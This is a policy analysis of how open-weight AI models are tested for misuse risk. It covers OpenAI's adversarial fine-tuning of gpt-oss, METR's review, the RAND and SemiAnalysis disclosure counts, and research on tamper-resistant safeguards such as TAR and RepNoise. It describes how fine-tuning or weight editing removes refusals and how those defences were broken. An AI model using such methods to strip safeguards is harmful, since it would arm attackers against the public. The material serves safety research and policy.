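Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that the code had about 26 initial signatories. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The 21 included OpenAI, which published gpt-oss-120b, and Mistral AI, which built its reputation on open weights.

Many of the most important open-weight developers were missing from that list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make the four Chinese models that Hedlin named, were also missing, as was Thinking Machines.

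A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the Act. If it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has to show by other adequate means that it complies. The European Commission then assesses those means, and may scrutinize the company more closely than it would a signatory. For signatories, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement focuses on whether they adhere to the code, so they know in advance what the Commission will check.

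The AI Office also needs enough specialists to judge those methods. In July 2025, the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs backed a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments.

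## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning test of gpt-oss

Signatories of the EU's code must bring out as much of a model's ability as a relevant attacker could, but they have to work out how themselves. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI, a signatory, published a detailed account of one attempt and released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at tasks relevant to biological weapons and hacking, then measured what it could do.

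### The modified model and the assumed attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models typically reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these figures describe only the version the developer releases. To find out what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into, OpenAI did its own adversarial fine-tuning, which it called malicious fine-tuning, and kept the resulting weights private.

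Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of roughly seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This excludes the largest AI companies, which have less need of gpt-oss because they can make their own models. SB 1047 would not have covered the attacker's fine-tuning, because a seven-figure budget is below the bill's $10 million minimum. The bill would not have covered gpt-oss-120b either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts its training at 2.1 million processor-hours, which at ordinary cloud prices would cost far less than the bill's $100 million threshold.

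The researchers did the extra training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They used the same internal system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. Because gpt-oss had already had a lot of this kind of training, they expected it to improve in particular dangerous areas but not to become much more capable overall.

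### What the extra training aimed at

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general tests. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

The researchers trained the biology version to research questions on the web and answer specialist questions. Early experiments had shown that models trailed human experts most at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, so the researchers created additional training material for that skill. Some of the data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. The researchers considered this an advantage because they were trying to measure the danger of the model helping novices, and a test with better data than novices could collect should overstate that danger.

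For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles where the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser, but OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also tracks a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this ability, because they judged the model far from a dangerous level and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

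### Results in biology

OpenAI used four main tests in biology. Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of know-how that people normally learn on the job or from others in the field. Gryphon Free Response consists of long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures, and TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that experts had used themselves and that aren't available online.

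The model scores below are from the study's charts, as reported in Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary of the study. The expert scores are from OpenAI's documents. All figures are percentages.

| Test | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss after | OpenAI o3 | Best other open model | Expert at the 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 63 |
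| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | About 20 (approximate expert baseline) |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 36.4 |

The summary matches the study's written results except on Tacit Knowledge, where Wallace and colleagues report that the altered model scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's hosted reasoning model. On the other three tests, o3 scored higher. The altered model easily beat the expert baseline on long written answers but scored only about half the baseline on ProtocolQA, even after extra training for that skill.

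Most of the improvement came from the simpler steps. According to Papernotes, removing refusals raised the Gryphon score from zero to 62.5, and web browsing then added about eight points on Tacit Knowledge. The specialised biology training added another 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test. These small gains could mean that gpt-oss was already close to the limit of what such training can extract, or that OpenAI's biology data was not very good.

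SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It scored higher than o3 on knowledge of dangerous pathogens (53.6 against 49.0) and slightly higher on molecular biology, but lower on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have (47.9 against 54.8). The study's abstract describes the altered model as weaker than o3, which fits the results of OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's scores. However, OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the model less reliable than o3 overall, with less depth in its answers.

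### Results in cybersecurity

Extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. On professional-level challenges kept out of the training data, the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3. It scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model completed any of them without help. OpenAI had no human baseline but expected a security professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges.

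Wallace and colleagues explain why the steps that helped in biology did not help in the hacking tests. The original gpt-oss never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered model did not try to use its browser in 74 percent of cases, and browsing produced useful information in only 4 percent. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

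They also tried having the model imitate successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. Finally, they estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again, using this formula for the percentage of challenges solved within *k* attempts:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for the likelihood that a model which fails once will fail again in the same way. After fitting the formula to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when using private machines to search open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

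### The two-part argument for release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the company's tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area.

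The other part concerned marginal risk in biology. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which anyone could already download. On most tests, at least one of these models scored close to the altered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presents this as a reason to believe that the net new harm from the release is limited.

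OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the other open models, and it mostly tested those without web access. It therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them, and so overstated the risk that gpt-oss adds. The claim that gpt-oss adds little risk holds for most of the tests. It is weakest on TroubleshootingBench, where both the original and the altered gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin. This was also one of the two tests on which models still fell short of strong experts, so the skill it measures still limits what models can do.

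The comparison also depended on what competitors released while OpenAI was testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. Their release made gpt-oss look less risky without changing what an attacker could do with it. Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warn that small increments can add up, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well, which is why the High threshold matters.

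High capability does not rule out a hosted release. OpenAI was already treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, and offered it behind safeguards that the company controlled.

### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. METR (2025) published its account of the review on 23 October. OpenAI had shown METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a smaller hosted model. The reviewers also met with the researchers and saw preliminary results for o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss afterwards, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

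METR's recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and better ways of drawing out or measuring dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing it was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 was close to the High threshold and ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which it had not beaten the expert baseline. In response, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also added training material closer to ProtocolQA, described its assumed attacker more clearly, reported how refusals affected the scores, and published data on whether more computing power per question improved the answers. METR considered five of its six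 urgent recommendations implemented. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's tally comes to eight.

OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. Outsiders can therefore check that the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on a given test, but not how far either model was from the High threshold. Publishing the thresholds would have been a small addition to a study that already reported its scores in detail.

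METR's independence was also limited because its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's account before publication. In the passage about the missing criteria, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI received 22 recommendations from the three outside reviewers and acted on 11. It rejected a recommendation to estimate what an attacker could do by combining models, using a closed model for most questions and an open one for those the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, since most were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the exercise would reveal little. That is probably true, but it also means that the tests are weak evidence of how useful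 a model without refusals would be for a real attack.

### From a lower bound to an estimate of the worst case

A fine-tuning test gives a lower bound on what the best attacker could extract from a model, since someone with a better method, more data or more patience may get more out of it. Release decisions depend on an upper bound, because the developer wants to know that no realistic attacker will get past the threshold.

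The gap between the two can be written down. Let *S* be the altered model's score in the developer's test, *S\** the highest score any attacker of the assumed kind could reach, and *T* the score at which the model becomes too dangerous to publish. The test guarantees only that *S* ≤ *S\**. For the release to be safe by this measure, the developer needs *S\** < *T*, which is the same as:

S* − S < T − S

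Any capability the test failed to draw out must be smaller than the gap between the test result and the threshold. A developer may treat the result as an estimate of the worst case if it has good evidence about the size of both, and if the test measures a skill that attackers lack.

OpenAI's study aimed to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do, according to a statement by its lead author, Eric Wallace, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. The study gives reasons to think that OpenAI missed little of the model's harmful ability. OpenAI used its best training methods and data that novices could not easily collect, and several further techniques hardly improved the scores. If different methods all stop at about the same level, the model is less likely to have much more ability that attackers could bring out.

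OpenAI's documents acknowledge that the test could still have underestimated what an attacker could do. The model card states that the cyber results are probably lower bounds, because better supporting software could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues list other shortcomings, including small training datasets, simple software tools and no attempt to combine gpt-oss with other models. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. Nobody directly tested the effect of restoring them, but an indirect comparison suggested that it would not have been an easy gain for an attacker, since gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had seen roughly twice as much biological material.

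The right side is harder to judge because *T* is secret. If the threshold for ProtocolQA were the strong expert's 54 percent, the altered model would have fallen about 26 points short. That margin would be comfortable, since nothing OpenAI tried moved the score by more than a few points. If OpenAI's threshold is lower or combines several tests, the margin might be much smaller. METR described o3 as close to High, and the altered gpt-oss matched o3 on some tests, so an outsider has no good way to tell how large the margin is.

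OpenAI's result is a reasonable estimate of the worst case in biology for a novice with some technical help in 2025, because few such attackers could have trained the model better than OpenAI did. The estimate is less reliable for skilled organisations. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes its own weights. OpenAI's assumptions exclude this case, but a malicious user with none of the start-up's expertise could download its model.

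The estimate also becomes less reliable over time. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed long tasks badly, and outsiders can improve that with better software around the same weights. OpenAI can repeat the test, but if the result were bad, it could only warn people. A developer publishing weights should therefore say how many years its estimate is meant to cover and leave a larger margin for a longer period, neither of which OpenAI's study does.

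### How the comparison with o3 has aged

The study uses o3 both as a rough marker of the High threshold and as a representative of the best closed models. Even after stronger models are released, o3 can still mark the threshold, provided that OpenAI judged it correctly and the threshold does not change. But o3 was already becoming less representative of the best closed models in August 2025, because OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as more dangerous in biology.

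Hosted models have improved a good deal since then. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model a score of 68 percent on World-Class Bio, about nine points above its predecessor, GPT-5.5. o3 had scored 54.8 percent on the same benchmark, though the test conditions may have differed. GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they evaluated was well below the High level. That was a fair description in mid-2025, but it would not fit Claude Mythos Preview, which has found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

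A developer that repeated OpenAI's method today, replacing o3 with the current best closed model, could easily report that its altered model "underperforms the frontier". That result would mean much less than it did in 2025, because a model can now trail the frontier and still be dangerous. Any threshold defined relative to other models has this weakness, including DeepSeek's. Keeping o3 as the baseline would avoid this problem, but a newer open model would probably beat o3 on many tests, and the developer would then need to know where the High threshold lies.

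The comparison with open models is also out of date. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all released successors to the models OpenAI used, so the marginal risk of a new release should now be measured against a much stronger baseline. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High capability, and that safe releases would then require new approaches, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

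Thinking Machines has since published a related test of versions of Inkling without refusals, which also relied on a comparison with existing open models. SecureBio's experts put questions to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, but they were assessing a hosted model, and removing guardrails is only part of what OpenAI did to gpt-oss. In its check of 37 model families, RAND looked at, among other things, how many other developers fine-tune their open models adversarially before release.

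## RAND's proposed evaluation standard and its check of 37 model families

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has studied how developers evaluate open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators largely designed existing practices for closed models, and that these practices fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches suited to those risks, then review 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family fulfilled the approaches they number PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

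RAND's summary of the study gives these totals but does not define PE1 to PE4 or name the family that met them. Other recent work, some of it by Stephen Casper, one of the RAND study's four authors, explains why tests designed for closed models are inadequate for open-weight ones. The totals also largely determine how much a rule based on the proposal would change.

### Why testing the released version is not enough

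A company that hosts its model can test roughly what its customers will use, including the filters, but many people who use open weights will run versions that differ from the files the company could test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of open weights requires analysing the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

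According to Exame, DeepSeek plans to run tests with its online protections switched off. These are only part of the testing needed, because they leave the model's trained refusals in place, and an attacker with the files can remove those too.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a developer evaluating and releasing a model *A*, which other people then turn into versions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. Some of these versions would have failed the same evaluation, but nobody has to check them before use. Removing safety training can take only a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. A customer could attempt something similar through a hosted fine-tuning service, but the provider could detect the attempt and revoke access. With downloaded weights, the difference between what the developer tested and what people run grows with each generation of derivatives.

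Public repositories host millions of models, and a substantial share are altered versions of a fairly small number of base models. Some are fine-tuned, some merge the weights of several models, and some are quantised, which means their weights are stored less precisely so that they fit on cheaper machines. Casper and colleagues note that even Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that violate its content policies. They want shared infrastructure for testing models in bulk, but tests that involve tampering are especially hard to scale because the evaluator has to pay to fine-tune the model for each test.

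A worst-case test like the one Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss avoids much of this work. If the developer's altered model is at least as dangerous as any that a realistic attacker would make, testing it also covers all the weaker derivatives. The result is less reliable for merged models, since another model may contribute a skill that the developer's fine-tuning could not produce.

The assumed budget affects what such a test can find. Removing refusals is cheap, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker who could pay for much more training. A developer that tests only the cheap attack will learn what its model can already do, but little about what a well-funded group could train it to do. The developer needs to publish the training method, the budget, the kind of data and tools it used, and the scores before and after training so that outsiders can judge the result. They can't do so from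 a technical report that says only that the company "red-teamed" its model, meaning that it tried to make the model misbehave.

### One family in 37

"Most" of 37 means at least 19. If at least 19 families fulfilled none of the approaches and one fulfilled PE1 to PE4, at most 17 fulfilled only some of them. At most 18 families can have fulfilled any given approach, so whichever one a legislator made compulsory, more than half the families in the review would have fallen short of it.

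The RAND totals are more striking because about nine of the review's sixteen months came after the EU's duties for models with systemic risk began to apply. But they are weak evidence about whether the EU's code works, because many of the largest open-weight developers had not signed it and the Commission could not yet impose fines.

They are also weak evidence about what companies do in private, because outside reviewers can count only the tests they can find. For example, DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model, in December 2025 and claimed that it competed with the top American models while remaining slightly behind them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the model's documentation did not mention any pre-release safety evaluation. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run such tests without sharing them, but said that outsiders had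 no way to know.

Some testing does take place in China, where CAICT, a government research institute, runs a safety benchmark that it updated every quarter, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. In the last quarter of 2024 it tested seven language models and nine models that also handle other media, including one from DeepSeek. The attacks included prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads. CAICT published the results without saying which company earned which score. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a procedure for 2026 that would be more open. Companies register for tests in June and July, and CAICT then issues certificates and publicises the results.

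A private test may persuade a company to hold a model back, but it gives outsiders no assurance because they have no evidence to examine. Asking for the results after the weights are public is too late. Hashim gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but it still circulates widely.

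The number of untested families does not measure how much danger went undetected. Hashim himself thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. A developer of a small translation model could reasonably argue the same about its model's weapons risk. The developer would need some evidence, but a short capability test might be enough, and a seven-figure fine-tuning exercise would waste money.

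### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results across a much larger group of models. The firm reviewed 857 releases by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, and found published results for 31 of them. Only nine releases had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

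According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded when each became public, under what licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards (the short documents that accompany a release), launch notes and technical reports. They counted a disclosure only if it contained a figure or a substantive finding about a named model. The finding could concern harmful output, attempts to get past safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety.

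| | RAND's review | SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Families of open-weight models | Individual releases, apparently both open and closed |
| Number | 37 | 857 |
| Period | 2025 to April 2026 | 2021 to 15 September 2026 |
| What counts | Fulfilling PE1 to PE4 | A specific published safety result for a named model |
| Result | One family fulfils PE1 to PE4; most fulfil none | 31 releases (3.6%); nine (1.1%) by launch |

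SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes or versions, which makes the percentage lower than a count by family would. If a company published ten sizes of a model and reported a thorough test of only the largest, SemiAnalysis would count one release with results and nine without. This method is strict, because a test of the most capable version often provides some evidence about the weaker ones. SemiAnalysis also warned against using the figures to rank the nine companies by safety, since the companies name and divide their versions differently.

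The standard is lenient in one respect, because it would count a refusal rate for the released model. The 31 releases may therefore include few or no tests of the kind that open-weight models need. According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The count also goes back to 2021, when models were much weaker, so a regulator would have learned little about severe risks from many of the missing results.

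The gap between 31 and nine matters more for published weights than for hosted models. In 22 cases a result existed but was not available by launch. The company may have run the test beforehand and written it up afterwards, but nobody outside the company could have used the result to question the release. Baptista notes in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that SemiAnalysis measured public disclosure, and that companies may have tested their models internally. The same caution applies to the RAND review.

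SemiAnalysis did not provide comparable figures for American developers, so its count cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less than their competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but the percentage of their releases with reports might also be low if every version and size were counted. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five American companies, including Meta and xAI, had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

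### What a legal requirement would change

SB 53 mostly wrote into law what large companies had already promised to do. A law requiring PE1 to PE4 would instead mandate a full set of tests that almost no developer of open weights now carries out, if the public record is even roughly accurate. One model family met all four, so the standard is achievable, but this is little evidence of whether a university laboratory or a start-up could afford it.

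Chinese developers would notice the change too. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework warns of models that deceive evaluators or conceal their abilities. But SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability, and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

Companies have become more cautious since RAND's review period ended. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had reduced the hacking-related functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. These changes are substantial, and a review covering the end of 2026 might well have better results than RAND's. But a company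 can weaken a model's hacking skills without checking how easily fine-tuning would restore them, and an evaluation standard for open weights would have to add that check.

A government could start with a smaller requirement by making developers publish, by the day they release the weights, which tests they ran on that exact version and whether they altered it before testing. This would add little work for developers that already test, and it would distinguish untested models from those whose tests were not reported, because developers that don't test would have to say so. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a suitable document, a "safety card" for open repositories that covers a model's heritage, the provenance of its alignment and its operational safety evaluation. People who publish fine-tuned versions could use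 the same card to show whether the original results still apply, though someone who deliberately removed the safeguards is unlikely to fill it in honestly.

Disclosure alone would not stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model that it had never tested properly. There is a good case for making adversarial fine-tuning compulsory now for models close to a dangerous level of capability, because waiting for it to become common practice would mean more releases that nobody can recall. The case is weak for the many small models far below that level. EU law requires regulators to keep their demands in proportion to their purpose, so a rule that imposed the same tests on every open-weight release would be hard to defend. The rule would therefore need an inexpensive first test to sort the models. That test would have to be run with the model's refusals removed, since a model that declines to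 answer can look much less capable than it is, as gpt-oss did on one of OpenAI's biology tests.

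## Requiring safeguards that survive modification

Testing a model with its refusals removed shows how dangerous it is without safeguards. A stricter duty would require safeguards that keep working after someone alters the weights. The EU's code comes close by calling for safeguards "sufficiently robust" against fine-tuning attacks, but it doesn't specify how strong an attack they must withstand or what score they must reach. Researchers have been developing such safeguards for several years, but outside testers have broken nearly all of those they tried.

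### Why refusals come off easily

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding refusals. This changes how the model responds to a harmful request but leaves most of its knowledge intact. An attacker only has to train it to answer again, which takes few examples.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more dangerous models become when their safeguards are removed. They removed the safeguards from five Llama-3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. On the four smaller models, they also used a second method, editing the weights directly, which needs no training. They then measured how often each model complied when asked dangerous questions about biology, and how accurately it answered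 harmless questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The product of the two is a score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference in this score between the released model and the same model without safeguards.

Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, while the models stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95 percent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from around 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. At 95 percent compliance, those accuracies would give scores of 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so the safety gap widened as models grew. The Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. A developer that tests only the released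 version could therefore conclude that its largest model is about as safe as its smallest.

Two model families are not enough to establish a general rule. The score is also a rough proxy, since a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place. The models had only ordinary safeguards, and a safeguard that survived tampering would narrow the gap.

### Training against a simulated attacker

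Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on a model's safeguards before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and added a basic safeguard that scrambles the model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. They then trained the model in two nested loops.

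1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to bring back the hazardous knowledge. A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.
2. In the outer loop, the developer measures how well the safeguard held in the attacked copy, then adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less.

The researchers repeated the outer loop 750 times. In symbols, they looked for the weights θ that minimise

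λ₁ · E[L₁(a(θ); D₁)] + λ₂ · L₂(θ; D₂)

- θ stands for the weights that the developer will publish.
- a is a simulated attack, drawn at random from a set of training attacks, and a(θ) stands for the weights after that attack.
- E is the average over those attacks.
- L₁ is a loss, meaning a number that training tries to reduce. It is low when the attacked model still handles D₁, a collection of hazardous text, badly.
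- L₂ is a second loss. It is low when the model, before any attack, still handles D₂, a collection of ordinary text, well.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and usefulness. For biology, the researchers used 4 and 1.

The choice of L₁ made a large difference. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Training the attacked model to spread its predictions over many possible next words worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

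Real attackers can train for much longer than 64 steps, so the method relies on resistance to short attacks carrying over to longer ones. Tamirisa and colleagues also assumed that an attacker would not use a significant fraction of the original training compute, because someone with that much compute could train an unprotected model instead.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests its method, TAR, on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Guessing scores 25 percent. The unprotected model answered 70.5 percent of the biology questions correctly, and the TAR model 28.1 percent. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2 percent, while models protected by four other methods averaged above 60 percent. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points,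 and it did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent against a model with ordinary refusal training.

### The claims of 2024 and the reruns

The first version of the TAR study claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. *Representation Noising* (2024) presented another method, RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal states on harmful questions towards random noise. The paper reported that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

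Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which first appeared in December 2024. They began with the developers' own models, code and attack settings, but ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. For TAR, they repeated three attacks of 1,000 steps, a fifth of the claimed limit. The original study had reported that two of these failed completely and the third recovered only part of the biology knowledge. In the reruns, each attack's best try scored above 60 percent on the WMDP biology questions. For RepNoise, the most successful try in some settings left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

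*Representation Noising* had already reported this sensitivity in an appendix. The safeguard survived three passes through the attack data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, so a safety claim should rest on the worst result. TAR's developers had reported an average over 28 attacks, and for biology, 20 of these were variations of the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset.

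Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the protected models on harmless material. The model protected with TAR regained most of its weapons-related knowledge after training on text that contained none, which could not have happened if TAR had removed that knowledge. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions. Both methods had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach without deleting it.

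The TAR study now claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, but acknowledges that the protection varies with the type of fine-tuning. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says the best methods applied after the main training withstand a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at most.

### TamperBench and longer attacks

Research groups had been testing their safeguards against different attacks, which made the results hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH* (February 2026), Hossain, Tseng and colleagues introduced a common test. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. The attacks included fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data, and changing a model's internal states while it runs.

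For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. They excluded any result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 percent of its original value. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they are.

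All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR reduced the worst case for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Few developers would accept such a loss of capability for so small a gain in safety.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two larger models. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Together with the safety gap results, this is a bad sign for large models, because they contain more knowledge and their safeguards seem no harder to remove.

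Defences did better against weak attacks. The researchers limited an attack to 64 steps, with 2 percent harmful data, and tuned the defences against it. This cut the harm score for a defence called Booster from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence had a harm score of at least 0.82.

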